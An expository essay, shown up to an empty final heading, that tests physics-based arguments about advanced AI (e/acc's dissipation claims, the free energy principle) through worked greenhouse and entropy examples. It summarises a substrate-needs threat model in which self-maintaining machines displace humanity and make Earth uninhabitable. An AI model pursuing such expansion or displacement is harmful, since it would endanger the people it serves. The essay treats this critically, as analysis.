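# Arguments from physics and thermodynamics about what advanced AI will do, and how much they prove

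## What these arguments claim and the kinds of step they contain

Some writers have tried to predict from physics what advanced artificial intelligence will do. They reason from energy, entropy, natural selection or the material computers are made of to conclusions about what such systems will want, how far they will spread and what will happen to people. These arguments appeal partly because the laws of thermodynamics apply even to machines that nobody has built yet. But the conclusions conflict. Depending on the writer, AI will fill the universe, push humanity aside, leave the Earth alone, never have goals of its own or never outthink people.

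The expansion argument comes from effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster technological progress. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, its founders, who write as Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, claim that matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself to capture more usable energy and turn more of it into entropy. They treat life as one result of this process and intelligence as a faster version of it. From this they infer that the odds favour larger and smarter civilisations, which will spread beyond the solar system, where most of the usable energy is, and will have to leave biology behind to do so. They conclude that people should help the process along.

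Remmelt's *The convergent dynamic we missed* presents the displacement argument, which its proponents call substrate-needs convergence. Remmelt learned the reasoning from the systems theorist Forrest Landry. On this argument, machines that keep themselves going must replace their worn-out parts, and parts whose side effects happen to create good conditions for making more such parts will become more common. Those conditions differ from the ones that living bodies need. For example, chip-making involves melting silicon at above 1,400 °C, while human chemistry runs near room temperature. Over time the machines would alter the planet until people could not live on it, whatever goals anyone had given them.

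Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, names three differences between organisms and algorithms: organisms manufacture themselves, they have no separation between "software" and "hardware", and they live in a world where most problems are ill-defined. The argument about goals rests on self-manufacture, which Jaeger calls autopoiesis. Metabolism contributes to it, because a living cell takes in energy and uses it to build the parts that let it take in more. The cell's primary goal, to go on existing, arises from that activity without anyone assigning it. People build the hardware an algorithm runs on and choose its targets. Jaeger concludes that the present kind of AI will never set its own goals.

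These arguments share some physics. Organised things wear out, and keeping them going takes a supply of usable energy.

### Entropy and free energy in a lit greenhouse

On a winter night, a lamp shines over trays of tomato seedlings in a small greenhouse. The air inside is at 300 kelvin (27 °C) and the air outside is at 270 kelvin (−3 °C). Heat leaks out through the glass, and the lamp replaces it.

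Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a given description of a system. A chapter of a free physics textbook, OpenStax's *Statistical Interpretation of Entropy and the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, introduces the idea with coins. Five coins can land in 32 different sequences. One of those is all heads, while ten have three heads and two tails. "Three heads and two tails" is a macrostate, a description of the whole, and each exact sequence is a microstate. With 100 coins the imbalance is enormous: one sequence gives all heads and about 10²⁹ give an even split. Ludwig Boltzmann turned this count into a physical quantity,

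S = k ln W,

where W is the number of microstates belonging to the macrostate and k, Boltzmann's constant, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Suppose the gardener opens a canister of carbon dioxide in one corner to feed the plants. The gas spreads through the greenhouse because the arrangements in which it fills the room vastly outnumber those in which it stays in the corner. The reasoning needs every microstate to be equally probable, an assumption that OpenStax calls crucial. If the coins are loaded, the count gives the wrong answer.

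Entropy is also defined in information theory, as the average uncertainty of a probability distribution, −Σ p log p. John Baez's *What Is Entropy?* describes it as the information that we lack about a situation but could in principle learn. Five fair coin tosses have an entropy of five bits, and calculating it does not involve energy. When all W microstates are equally probable, the formula reduces to log W, which equals the physical entropy up to a constant factor. The two do not always agree, and Frigg and Werndl warn in *Entropy* that definitions differ between fields and even within one field.

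For heat, a more practical formula is Q/T, the change in entropy when an amount of heat Q enters or leaves something large enough to stay at temperature T. If 3,000 joules leak from the greenhouse at 300 kelvin into the night air at 270 kelvin, the greenhouse loses 3,000/300 = 10 joules per kelvin of entropy and the air gains 3,000/270, or about 11.1, so the total rises by about 1.1. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with anything else, never falls. Heat doesn't flow by itself from the cold air into the warm greenhouse, because that would lower the total, so gardeners use lamps to replace the heat that leaks out.

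The leak destroys no energy, but it reduces the work that can be done with it. Before the leak, an ideal engine running between the greenhouse and the night air could have turned a fraction 1 − 270/300 of the 3,000 joules into work, or 300 joules. Afterwards, it could get no work from them. OpenStax's *Entropy and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* gives the general rule that the work lost equals the rise in entropy multiplied by the lowest temperature available. Here that is 1.11 × 270, which is again about 300 joules. Thermodynamic free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work. In its simplest form it is F = U − TS, the total energy minus temperature times entropy. The electricity going into the lamp is almost all free energy, and the lukewarm air drifting off the roof has very little. Dissipation is the conversion of usable energy into heat, which raises the entropy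 of the surroundings.

While the lamp is on, the greenhouse is a driven system because an outside source of work keeps it away from equilibrium, the state in which temperatures have evened out and nothing further happens. In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) study the general case, in which an external field does work on a large number of particles in contact with a heat bath (a reservoir at constant temperature). In the greenhouse, the lamp supplies the work and the night air is the bath. Their own example is a planet driven far from equilibrium by sunlight, with whales and algae in its oceans. A driven system doesn't have to contain anything alive. Jaeger mentions hurricanes and candle flames, which also keep their shape by using up free energy.

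As a tomato seedling grows, it turns water and carbon dioxide into a far more ordered plant, which lowers the entropy of that matter. The second law of thermodynamics allows this because the plant is not isolated. The law applies to the plant, the lamp, the power station and the night air together, and the heat that leaves the greenhouse adds much more entropy outside than the plant removes inside.

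Bunn (2009), in *Evolution and the second law of thermodynamics*, did this calculation for the whole Earth. The planet absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Dividing that by a surface temperature of roughly 300 kelvin gives 4 × 10¹⁴ joules per kelvin of new entropy every second. To avoid underestimating the order in living things, Bunn assumed that every atom of the biosphere started in a simple gas and ended in one exact arrangement with no entropy. The total reduction is then only about 10⁴⁴ times Boltzmann's constant. Sunlight produces enough entropy to offset that in around 10⁷ seconds, less than a year, while life took four billion years to develop.

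Bunn was correcting an earlier estimate by the physicist Daniel Styer, who had assumed that evolution makes each organism a thousand times more improbable per century. Bunn thought that figure much too small, since assembling the proteins of one *E. coli* bacterium would alone require a factor of 10²⁵. The correction doesn't change the outcome, because both estimates give a rate of entropy decrease far below the rate at which entropy passes through the Earth. Klauber (2009), in *Evolution and Earth's Entropy*, puts Styer's rate at about 3 × 10² joules per kelvin per second and Bunn's upper limit at about 10⁴, compared with 4 × 10¹⁴ passing through.

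The second law of thermodynamics allows tomatoes to grow in a greenhouse, but it doesn't explain why there are any. An empty greenhouse with the lamp on turns electricity into heat as thoroughly as a full one.

### Six kinds of step

The step from the lamp to the tomatoes needs further premises about seeds, water and what tomato plants usually do. Arguments about AI also need more than thermodynamics to reach a conclusion, and the extra premises are of several kinds. Separating them helps because a check that would settle one kind is useless for another.

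| Kind of step | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical law | The entropy of an isolated system never falls. | Proof: does the conclusion follow from the law, and do the law's conditions hold here? |
| Definition | "General intelligence" includes setting one's own goals. | Usage: does the word keep one meaning throughout, and is it the meaning readers have in mind? |
| Boundary condition | The Earth absorbs 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. | Measurement |
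| Bridging premise | Systems that dissipate more are more intelligent. | Experiment, with a separate measure for each side of the link |
| Empirical generalisation | Living things act to stay alive. | Experiment and observation across many cases, including a search for exceptions |
| Value premise | People should speed up the growth of intelligence. | Moral argument |

The physical laws used in these arguments passed their experimental tests long ago, so disputes about them are nearly always about whether the author has applied them correctly. The usual mistake, which Bunn's paper addresses, is applying a law for isolated systems to a system that is not isolated.

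Definitions are easy to overlook because they often look like findings. Jaeger lists seven characteristics of general intelligence, among them reasoning, learning, common sense and "autonomously defining and adjusting goals". By this definition, a system without goals of its own lacks general intelligence, and no experiment could show otherwise. In the displacement argument, "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) means machinery with a general capacity to maintain its own components, factories included. Someone who uses "AGI" for a very capable program on rented servers is talking about something else. Neither definition is a mistake, but each argument's conclusion applies only to what its definition covers.

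A boundary condition is a fact about a particular system that we need, along with a law, to predict anything. The temperatures inside and outside the greenhouse are boundary conditions, and without them we can't use the second law to calculate the entropy of the leak. Lineweaver and Egan explain in *Life, gravity and the second law of thermodynamics* that every dissipative structure, including life, exists because the universe began in a state of low entropy and has not yet reached equilibrium. That starting point is also a boundary condition, which the second law does not supply. Jaeger uses the term for the constraints that a cell's enzymes and membranes place on its chemistry, and similarly argues that the laws of physics do not fully determine which constraints a living thing will build next.

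Bridging premises link a physical quantity to something about minds. For a greenhouse, such a premise might be that a higher electricity bill means a cleverer gardener. That might be true, but to find out, one would have to assess the gardeners separately and compare the results with the bills. Jezos and Bayeslord rely on a premise of this kind when they describe intelligence as a specialised form of matter's tendency to adapt to its energy supply. A writer can easily use a bridging premise without noticing, as Klauber nearly does. Klauber says that people leave low-entropy arrangements behind them and gives two examples, stone cathedrals and societies that grew out of clans, but then admits that the second may mix up the metaphor of entropy with its definition. A physicist can count arrangements of stones, but it is much less clear what would count as an arrangement of a society.

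An empirical generalisation reports what usually happens, so it can hold despite exceptions that would disprove a law. Jaeger says that the primary goal of any organism is to continue existing, and adds in a footnote that some organisms sacrifice themselves, mostly for offspring or relatives. The generalisation still holds for most purposes, but it is unclear how far it extends beyond the cases it is based on, such as to machines.

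One sentence can contain several of these steps. In "The lamp is on, so there will be tomatoes by June, so leave it on", the lamp is a boundary condition. The prediction also depends on other boundary conditions that are assumed (seeds, water, no frost through a broken pane) and on a generalisation about tomato plants. The advice to leave the lamp on depends on an unstated value premise, that somebody wants tomatoes.

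### Can, will and should

The strength of the claim also changes over the course of the same sentence, as it does in arguments about AI. "Physics allows it", "physics makes it likely" and "it should happen" are different claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the next.

Knowing that physics allows an outcome tells us very little about how likely it is. Perunov and colleagues note that in their framework, a blue whale has a probability above zero of spontaneously turning into many smaller fish within five minutes. A claim about likelihood has to compare outcomes, so they write theirs as a ratio of the probabilities that a system will end up in one macrostate or another. That ratio depends on how the system's particles interact and how an outside source drives it, so it can differ between systems.

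People can agree with most of an argument but disagree about whether it shows that its conclusion is likely or that it must be true. Under another of Remmelt's posts, *The Control Problem*, a commenter called the displacement of people by machines a plausible scenario, valuable for making the danger concrete, but not a logical necessity. Remmelt answered that the conclusion does follow from the stated premises. When the commenter suggested that the reasoning showed at most that keeping such machines safe is impossible in practice, Remmelt replied that this too would justify doing everything possible to restrict corporate AI development. That reply is a claim about what people should do, and it depends on a value premise that both of them probably share, that human extinction would be terrible.

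Statements of fact alone do not logically imply what anyone ought to do. An argument that concludes that people should do something therefore needs at least one premise about what is good, whether stated or unstated. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Where Is This All Heading?* (2024) applies the distinction to effective accelerationism. The essay is sympathetic to the movement's account of how complex systems arise but declines to derive a duty from it. It accepts that free energy can do useful work, but argues that what counts as useful depends on who is asking. Machines might rebuild the solar system as a single intricate crystal with very low entropy, and one could still ask what it was for. Jezos and Bayeslord say they aim to follow the "will of the universe", meaning a thermodynamic bias towards greater and smarter civilisations. Whether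 that bias exists and how strong it is are questions for physics, but the claim that people ought to follow it is a value premise.

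## Derivations from thermodynamics and the claim that nature favours expanding intelligence

Effective accelerationism takes its physics from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England and colleagues' theory of how matter organises itself when driven by an outside source of energy. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from that theory and ends with advice on how to live, using several of the kinds of step described above to get from one to the other.

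| Step in the chain | Kind of step |
|---|---|
| The odds exponentially favour futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. | Physical law, with its conditions left out |
| Life copies itself because more consumers of free energy produce entropy faster. | Empirical generalisation (living things copy themselves) with a physical cause attached |
| Intelligence is the same kind of adaptation on a shorter timescale. | Bridging premise |
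| Consciousness appears once intelligence passes a threshold, and unconscious intelligence would lose out thermodynamically. | Two bridging premises |
| Capitalism is a form of intelligence. | Definition |
| Free markets find uses for energy better than central planners do. | Empirical generalisation |
| Most free energy lies beyond the solar system. | Boundary condition |
| People should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up. | Value premise |

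The market steps depend on evidence from economics, though Jezos and Bayeslord also use Fisher's theorem, a result about natural selection, to argue for variety. The other steps all depend on the opening claim about odds, which Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who writes as Beff Jezos, repeated on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). Verdon said that arrangements of matter that are better at acquiring free energy and giving off heat are "exponentially more likely", so the universe has a bias towards certain futures. The exponential comes from a real equation, but that equation also contains other terms.

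### The equation behind "exponentially more likely"

Suppose a 100-gram tomato falls a metre from its bench to the greenhouse floor. About one joule of energy ends up as heat in the floor and the air. Newton's laws would also allow the reverse, in which the atoms of the floor all happen to push together and throw the tomato back onto the bench. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks worked out how much less likely the reverse is. For any exact path that the particles follow,

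P(reverse path) / P(forward path) = e^(−Q/kT),

where Q is the heat that goes into the surroundings and T is their temperature.

Counting microstates shows roughly where the exponential comes from. Heat Q raises the entropy of surroundings at temperature T by Q/T. Since S = k ln W, this multiplies the number of microstates available to the surroundings by e^(Q/kT). Only about one in e^(Q/kT) of those microstates would send the heat back the way it came. For the tomato, Q/kT is about 2.4 × 10²⁰.

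Nobody can follow every particle, so Perunov and colleagues use a version for macrostates. Call the starting macrostate I and a later one II. Then

P(II → I) / P(I → II) = ⟨e^(−ΔS)⟩.

The numerator is the chance of returning to I if all the particles reverse direction and the outside driving runs backwards. ΔS is the total change in entropy, in units of k, and the angle brackets stand for an average over all the paths from I to II.

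Both formulas compare a change with its own reversal, not with a different future, and the two comparisons are easy to confuse. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, reports an anonymous referee's warning that a path that absorbs work is more likely than its own reverse but may be less likely than a completely different path from the same starting point.

To compare futures, Perunov and colleagues write the macrostate formula once for outcome II and once for a rival outcome III, and divide one by the other. They assume that the driving lasts long enough for the system to lose track of its exact starting arrangement, and that the microstates within each macrostate are about equally probable. They also average over the likely paths only. The result is

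ln [P(I → II) / P(I → III)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ,

where each Δ means the value for II minus the value for III. The four quantities are:

- Ω, the phase-space volume, which is the number of microscopic arrangements that fit the outcome. This is the term that makes an even split of coins more likely than all heads.
- R, the reversal probability, which is the chance of returning from the outcome to the start in the same amount of time. Low barriers make a journey easy in both directions, so outcomes that are easy to return from are also easy to reach.
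- Ψ, the average heat dissipated on the way to the outcome, in units of kT.
- Φ, the fluctuations, a correction that grows as the heat varies more from one path to another.

Suppose outcomes II and III differ only in heat, with the route to II giving off 10 kT more. At greenhouse temperature that is only 4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, but it makes II more likely by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. If II also lies behind a chemical barrier, so that its reversal probability is e⁻¹² times that of III, the exponents sum to 10 − 12 = −2. The odds are then about 7 to 1 against II, although it still gives off more heat. Even without the barrier, irregular dissipation can cancel II's advantage. If the heat on the way to II follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.5 kT, while the heat on the way to III is steady, Φ is 4.5²/2, or about 10, which offsets the extra 10 kT.

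So "exponentially more likely" is correct when the other three terms are equal. Verdon's version omits that condition.

Perunov and colleagues themselves give two reasons to doubt that such a formula could be useful. Finding R requires the rate of every transition the system can make, and anyone who had all those rates could "run a fully-detailed microscopic simulation and just see what happens". The formula also contains exponential averages, and the paths that contribute most to them are too rare for anyone to observe. Averaging over the likely paths avoids the second problem but still requires R, which nobody can calculate for anything as complicated as a pond.

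The remaining argument is qualitative. Even among outcomes that have equally many microscopic arrangements and are equally easy to reach, there should be an enormous variety, and the likely ones should be those that formed through high and reliable dissipation. Perunov and colleagues say explicitly that they do not predict the maximising of average dissipation alone. A system can give off a great deal of heat erratically, or while repeatedly cycling through the same states.

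Their simplest example is a particle in the middle one of three dips in a row. An outside force raises and lowers the left-hand dip together with the barrier in front of it, so that getting back to the middle is equally hard from either side. The particle then tends to drift left. At the most favourable moment of each cycle, the odds in favour of left are exactly e raised to the power of the extra heat. But they had to design the driving force to keep the return probabilities equal, and sunlight falling on a planet is not designed to do that.

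### What the simulations found

Ψ measures the heat given off while a structure was forming. An argument for ever-growing energy use requires knowing how much energy the finished structure will absorb, which cannot be inferred from Ψ.

Simulations have given mixed support for this. Perunov and colleagues mention one in which a toy chemical mixture, driven at a chosen frequency, came to resonate at that frequency. They compare it with another group's experiment, in which silver nanorods assembling under coloured light became tuned to the colour. *On the Thermodynamics of Prediction under Dissipative Adaptation* (Ueltzhöffer, 2020) cites later simulations by Horowitz and England and by Kachman, Owen and England as support for the theory, because the driven systems settled into states that depended on their history of dissipation. But Marsh reports a result from Kachman, Owen and England in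 which absorbing a lot of work produced irreversible change, and the final states were worse at absorbing work than the ones before them.

Both results are compatible with the theory. Only the first kind helps effective accelerationism, which needs matter to keep getting better at capturing energy.

The theory gives little support to the step about replication either. Perunov and colleagues do not assume that anything in the system can copy itself, and they suggest that sand dunes, snowflakes and hurricanes may be "well-adapted" structures even though they weren't copied from earlier ones. They say the thermodynamic account and Darwin's become the same when a system does consist of replicators. England had also shown earlier that each act of self-copying must, on average, give off some minimum amount of heat. Jezos and Bayeslord suggest that living things replicate in order to produce heat,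 but England's result shows only that heat is an unavoidable result of replication.

### Maximum entropy production

According to the stronger maximum entropy production principle, a driven system with enough freedom settles into the state that produces entropy fastest under its constraints. If this were a general law, the argument would be much simpler, because we could ignore R and just ask which future dissipates most.

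The principle has had some success. In the 1970s Garth Paltridge assumed that the Earth's atmosphere maximises its entropy production and calculated temperatures that roughly agreed with the measured ones. Others later made similar calculations for Mars and for Saturn's moon Titan. But physicists still disagree about how to derive the principle and even how to state it. In some versions entropy production is maximised over the whole system, and in others it is maximised locally. Critics have published counterexamples, and defenders reply that these fall outside the principle's scope. Living things operate far from equilibrium, and Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, say that such principles generally hold only close to it, where flows are proportional to the forces behind them.

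Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, defend a version in which a system takes the available path that dissipates energy fastest at every moment. They concede that the field lacks precise, reproducible experiments. They also warn that the argument can become circular, because one can call any rate a system reaches the maximum and say that the constraints allowed no more. To avoid this, they built an electrical circuit whose maximum rate they could calculate before switching it on.

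The circuit sends current through a fixed resistor and then through a vial of silver particles in alcohol. The electric field pulls the particles into a conducting chain, so the current rises. If the chain had no resistance, the circuit would produce heat at its maximum rate, V²/R, where V is the supply voltage and R is the fixed resistance. In 21 runs with silver flakes, the final current averaged 96.6% of its maximum. Han and colleagues then connected two vials side by side. In 14 of 15 runs, only one vial formed a lasting chain, because the first chain to form lowered the voltage across both vials and left too little for a lasting chain in the other.

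The measurements are careful, but they are a weak test of the principle. A chain had formed in all 21 runs in that average. In similar tests with silver nanowires, some samples never formed one because the silver sank to the bottom first. More importantly, the supply kept the voltage fixed, so anything that lowered the resistance necessarily increased the total heat. If the supply had fixed the current instead, a chain would have reduced the heat. That experiment could distinguish a law of maximum entropy production from the ordinary tendency of metal particles to line up in an electric field.

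The result also depends on whether one measures dissipation in the vial or in the whole circuit. As the flakes formed a good chain, the heat produced inside the vial rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, while the heat produced by the whole circuit approached its maximum.

Han and colleagues then turn from this circuit to the future of civilisation, using the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they can harness the energy reaching a planet, the output of a star or the output of a galaxy. They write that climbing the scale is "not optional or cultural" but a thermodynamic trajectory, and that humanity might reach the three levels in about the years 2600, 4100 and 5600. They call these dates probable rather than definite, and get them by extending two centuries of growth in energy use, at about 1.5% a year, over the next three and a half thousand years. The calculation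 doesn't use the entropy principle, so the forecast is an empirical generalisation.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, apply similar reasoning to AI. They appeal to the constructal law, a proposed principle that flowing systems evolve to let their currents move more easily, and to the idea that open systems evolve to maximise the flow and dissipation of energy. They conclude that the growth of intelligence is a physical imperative and that halting it would contradict the nature of life.

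This is hard to reconcile with the rest of Zhu and Zhu's paper. They sketch four possible futures for the world's heat output, and in one of them regulation holds it permanently below its earlier level. If regulators can do that, the imperative is at most a tendency. They also recommend AI partly because it could reduce the heat wasted by badly routed ships and inefficient organisations. But if nature favoured maximum dissipation, cutting waste would go against it as much as halting growth would.

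### From dissipation to intelligence and consciousness

Verdon supports the link between life and dissipation by noting that people produce far more heat than a rock of similar mass. They do, but so does a furnace, which is neither alive nor intelligent. To connect dissipation with intelligence, one would have to show that systems which dissipate more also perform some task better.

Baiesi and Maes tested a narrower version of this idea in models of three biological processes. The first was the movement of kinesin, a protein that carries cargo around the cell and uses the molecule ATP as fuel. In a model fitted to experimental data, they raised the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimolar, the range typical of living cells. Kinesin's efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar. Beyond that, adding ATP increased dissipation and lowered efficiency. In a model of the daily body clock, timing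 was most regular at an intermediate rate of dissipation. In a model of how a sense adjusts to a steady stimulus, accuracy was also highest at an intermediate rate.

Dissipation reflects the imbalance between a system's forward and backward jumps between two states, but performance also depends on how often the system jumps in either direction. Baiesi and Maes illustrate this with a walker on a line with obstacles. As the force on the walker increases, dissipation approaches an upper limit while forward progress drops to zero, because the walker spends more and more time stuck.

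These are models, and many real systems may well work better with more power. But the models are enough to show that more dissipation doesn't always mean better performance, so an argument can't simply assume that it does.

Ueltzhöffer offers a more promising route from thermodynamics to intelligence, and it starts from efficiency. When a system responds to a changing environment,

(information stored about the present) − (the part that helps predict the next moment) ≤ W/kT,

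where W is the average work that the system dissipates. Memory that doesn't help with prediction therefore has an energy cost. Ueltzhöffer argues that where usable energy is scarce, a structure can't afford much waste, so whatever it remembers had better be predictive. The second law can still favour such a structure over none at all, because it drains a source of free energy that would otherwise have stayed untouched.

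Ueltzhöffer derives the pressure towards intelligence from using resources sparingly, whereas Jezos and Bayeslord derive it from consumption. The inequality doesn't require anything to become intelligent, since a brick stores almost no information about its surroundings and so satisfies it easily. The argument therefore depends on Ueltzhöffer's further premises about scarcity and complexity, and the paper leaves the simulations that would test them to future work.

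The claim about consciousness has even less support. Jezos and Bayeslord write that there is no need to worry about creating "zombie" forms of higher intelligence, because these would be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage. In philosophy, a zombie behaves exactly as a conscious being does but has no experiences. If an AI zombie moved the same matter and used the same energy as its conscious counterpart, all four terms of the formula would be the same for both, and thermodynamics could not favour either.

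Jezos and Bayeslord may have a looser meaning in mind, in which unconscious systems behave differently and gather less energy. That is an empirical claim, and testing it would require a measure of consciousness that doesn't rely on intelligence or energy use, which they don't offer. They also suggest that consciousness arises automatically once intelligence is high enough, in which case there would be no highly intelligent zombies to lose the competition.

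### A tree, a planet and a black hole

The claim about what the universe favours can also be checked against particular cases, such as an apple tree. If an invisible wall around the tree and its soil let through only light and heat, the light would end up as heat whether it landed on leaves or bare ground. The tree stores some of the energy as sugar for a while, but releases it when it burns the sugar or dies and rots. Whether the tree produces slightly more entropy than bare soil depends on details such as the soil's colour. A black solar panel connected to a heater might produce more than either, so dissipation doesn't explain why the tree is there.

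The whole Earth similarly radiates away about as much energy as it absorbs in the long run, whether or not anything lives on it. Mercury is smaller but much closer to the Sun, and it receives between about two-thirds and one and a half times as much total sunlight as the Earth, depending on where it is in its orbit. It turns that sunlight into heat and has no known life. The two planets differ in temperature, water and chemistry, which enter the formula through Ω and R. To find those terms for an unfamiliar planet, we would have to work out its chemistry in detail, and we would then have little need for the formula.

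The formula does not apply to the universe as a whole, because it describes a system driven by an outside source, and as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe does work on it. If we ignore this problem, we can still ask which processes produce the most entropy.

Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, estimated the entropy of the observable universe's contents. In units of Boltzmann's constant, all the stars together have about 9.5 × 10⁸⁰, the photons, mostly radiation left over from the Big Bang, have about 5.4 × 10⁸⁹, and the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies have about 3.1 × 10¹⁰⁴. The cosmic event horizon, the boundary beyond which light can never reach us, has 2.6 × 10¹²². Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy*, raise the horizon figure to 2.99 × 10¹²² and note that most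 earlier studies also found that giant black holes hold more entropy than any of the universe's other contents.

These are totals, while the claim that nature favours expanding intelligence is about how fast entropy increases. Black holes rank first by that measure too, since matter falling into them produces vastly more entropy than any other known source, according to *Replacing Anthropy with entropy* (2008).

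Dropping matter into a black hole can create far more entropy than a civilisation could by using it as fuel. If a civilisation converted a kilogram of matter entirely into energy and released that as heat at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of empty space, it would create about 2 × 10³⁹ units of entropy. Dropping the same kilogram into a black hole three times as heavy as the Sun would create about 3 × 10⁴⁷, over a hundred million times as much.

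Or suppose a civilisation uses all the starlight in its galaxy, say 10³⁷ watts, and releases it at the same low temperature. To protect an inhabited planet, it prevents two black holes of three solar masses each from merging. A black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, so the merger would have created nearly 2 × 10⁷⁸ units of entropy. The civilisation would need about 200 billion years of normal activity to produce that much. If nature favours processes that increase entropy, intelligent life is therefore a poor example of one.

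Defenders of the theory reply that dissipative adaptation never predicted the state with the highest entropy. The Earth would have much more entropy as a black hole, but an enormous barrier stands in the way, and the R term accounts for barriers. This is correct, but it means that the theory's predictions depend on R. Barriers may also stand between the present and a galaxy full of intelligent machines, and nobody has calculated R for that outcome either.

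Another reply is that the theory's predictions depend on where we draw the system's boundary. Most sunlight passes straight through a region of air a hundred metres above the ground, so a structure that absorbed light there would increase the region's dissipation, even though the ground would have absorbed the same light a moment later. Some regions will therefore favour the growth of organised structures. This answers the objection that the tree and the Earth refute the theory, but it also makes the theory local. A prediction about one patch of air doesn't extend to the universe, and a different boundary can reverse the answer, as it did with the vial and the circuit.

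### Following the "will of the universe"

Even if all of these objections failed and physics did favour larger and smarter civilisations, the conclusion that people should help them along would still need a value premise. A commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because, the doctor says, it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor may be right about the nitrogen cycle, but that does not justify letting her die.

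There is also some tension between the prediction and the advice. Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the laws of physics make a better and grander future statistically likely, "and we can make it so". Verdon started the movement because pessimism was spreading and, in Verdon's view, expecting a worse future helps bring it about. If that is right, the outcome depends partly on what people believe and choose, so the thermodynamic bias can't be strong enough to settle it. Verdon also adds the judgement that the likely future is "better", since entropy doesn't measure how good an outcome is.

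Hammond's essay for the Foundation for American Innovation accepts the movement's physics but not the duty the movement derives from it. This sympathy with the movement leads Hammond to take the risk of AI causing human extinction seriously. Hammond thinks civilisation may inevitably enter a new phase, as cooling water turns to ice, but the laws of thermodynamics don't determine what form that phase will take. Many outcomes may be physically possible, some much better for people than others. Hammond finds this hopeful, since people acting together might still influence which one occurs.

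## Principles that may be true by definition

The thermodynamic argument for expansion depends on quantities that nobody can calculate. Some researchers have proposed principles so general that they seem to avoid this problem. If everything that persists must behave in a certain way, then any AI that persists must too, whatever its details. The best known of these principles is the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed as a theory of the brain and later extended to anything that stays distinct from its surroundings.

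### The free energy principle

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, ask what things must do if they exist, whereas many theories in biology try to explain what things must do in order to exist. Their answer depends on their definition of a thing, which requires a boundary and a steady state.

The boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of states such that, once we know them, we can learn nothing more about the inside by learning about the outside. A cell's blanket is roughly its membrane and the machinery just beneath it. Friston and colleagues divide the blanket into sensory states, which the inside does not directly influence, and active states, which the outside does not directly influence.

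At a steady state, the probabilities of finding the system in each of its states no longer change, although the system may keep moving. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) gives the example of a cup of coffee that someone keeps stirring after the cream has mixed in. The coffee keeps moving, but the concentrations stay the same.

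Let η stand for the outside states and π for the thing's own states, meaning its inside and its blanket. The steady state supplies the probabilities p, and q is a guess about the outside, also in the form of probabilities. Variational free energy is then

F = D[q(η) ‖ p(η | π)] − ln p(π).

- −ln p(π) is the surprisal, which is high when the thing is in a state that it rarely occupies.
- D measures how far the guess q is from p(η | π), the correct probabilities for the outside given the thing's own state. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise.

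F is therefore never lower than the surprisal. When the surprisal is too hard to calculate, statisticians often use F instead, adjusting a guess until F is as low as possible. F is called a free energy because it can also be written as an average energy minus an entropy, like the thermodynamic U − TS. But the entropy here is uncertainty about the outside, and Friston and colleagues say that F is not the free energy of physics.

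For each sensory state there is a most likely internal state. Friston and colleagues define q so that this internal state represents the correct probabilities of the external states. This makes D zero by definition, so F equals the surprisal. They can then rewrite the equations for the internal states as movement down the slope of F, plus some circulation. Statisticians also lower F when they make inferences, so one can describe the internal states as inferring the external ones.

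A system at steady state spends most of its time in the states it usually occupies, which by definition have low surprisal. Friston and colleagues therefore call the free energy principle "(almost) tautological". They compare it to the principle of least action, which physicists can use to calculate the path of a ball but not to learn how to throw one.

Millidge and colleagues think the comparison with the principle of least action is too generous. Not every imaginable system follows a least-action principle, so physicists made a discovery when they found that much of nature does. Millidge and colleagues prefer a comparison with Noether's theorem, which proves that certain symmetries correspond to certain conservation laws, whatever the world is like. Friston and colleagues concede in a footnote that this may be the better analogy.

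### Two greenhouses that infer each other

Two identical greenhouses stand side by side with double glazing between them. Call the temperature of the neighbour's air y, the pane on its side s, the pane on our side a and our own air x, each measured as a difference from its usual value. Each temperature drifts back towards normal, responds half as strongly to whatever it touches, and gets random nudges from draughts. Our air, for example, follows

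dx/dt = −x + a/2 + noise.

The influences are equal in both directions, so the two panes form an exact Markov blanket. If the neighbour's pane is 3 degrees warmer than usual, the neighbour's air is most likely 1.5 degrees warmer than usual, our pane 2 degrees warmer and our air 1 degree warmer. Multiplying the most likely rise in our air's temperature by 1.5 gives the best estimate of the rise in the neighbour's air temperature. In the language of the principle, our air encodes a belief about the neighbour's air.

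If the noise has a strength of one unit, the slope of the free energy F with respect to x is x − a/2. Saying that our air moves down the slope of free energy is therefore the same, mathematically, as saying that it warms or cools towards a value set by the pane. Neither description implies that the air has a goal in the ordinary sense.

Friston and colleagues point out that the same description applies if we swap the labels "inside" and "outside", so the neighbour's air also infers ours. They intend the principle for larger things, with more internal and active states than sensory ones. We could meet that condition by measuring our air and our pane at many points, but the greenhouse still wouldn't want anything.

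### What follows for AI

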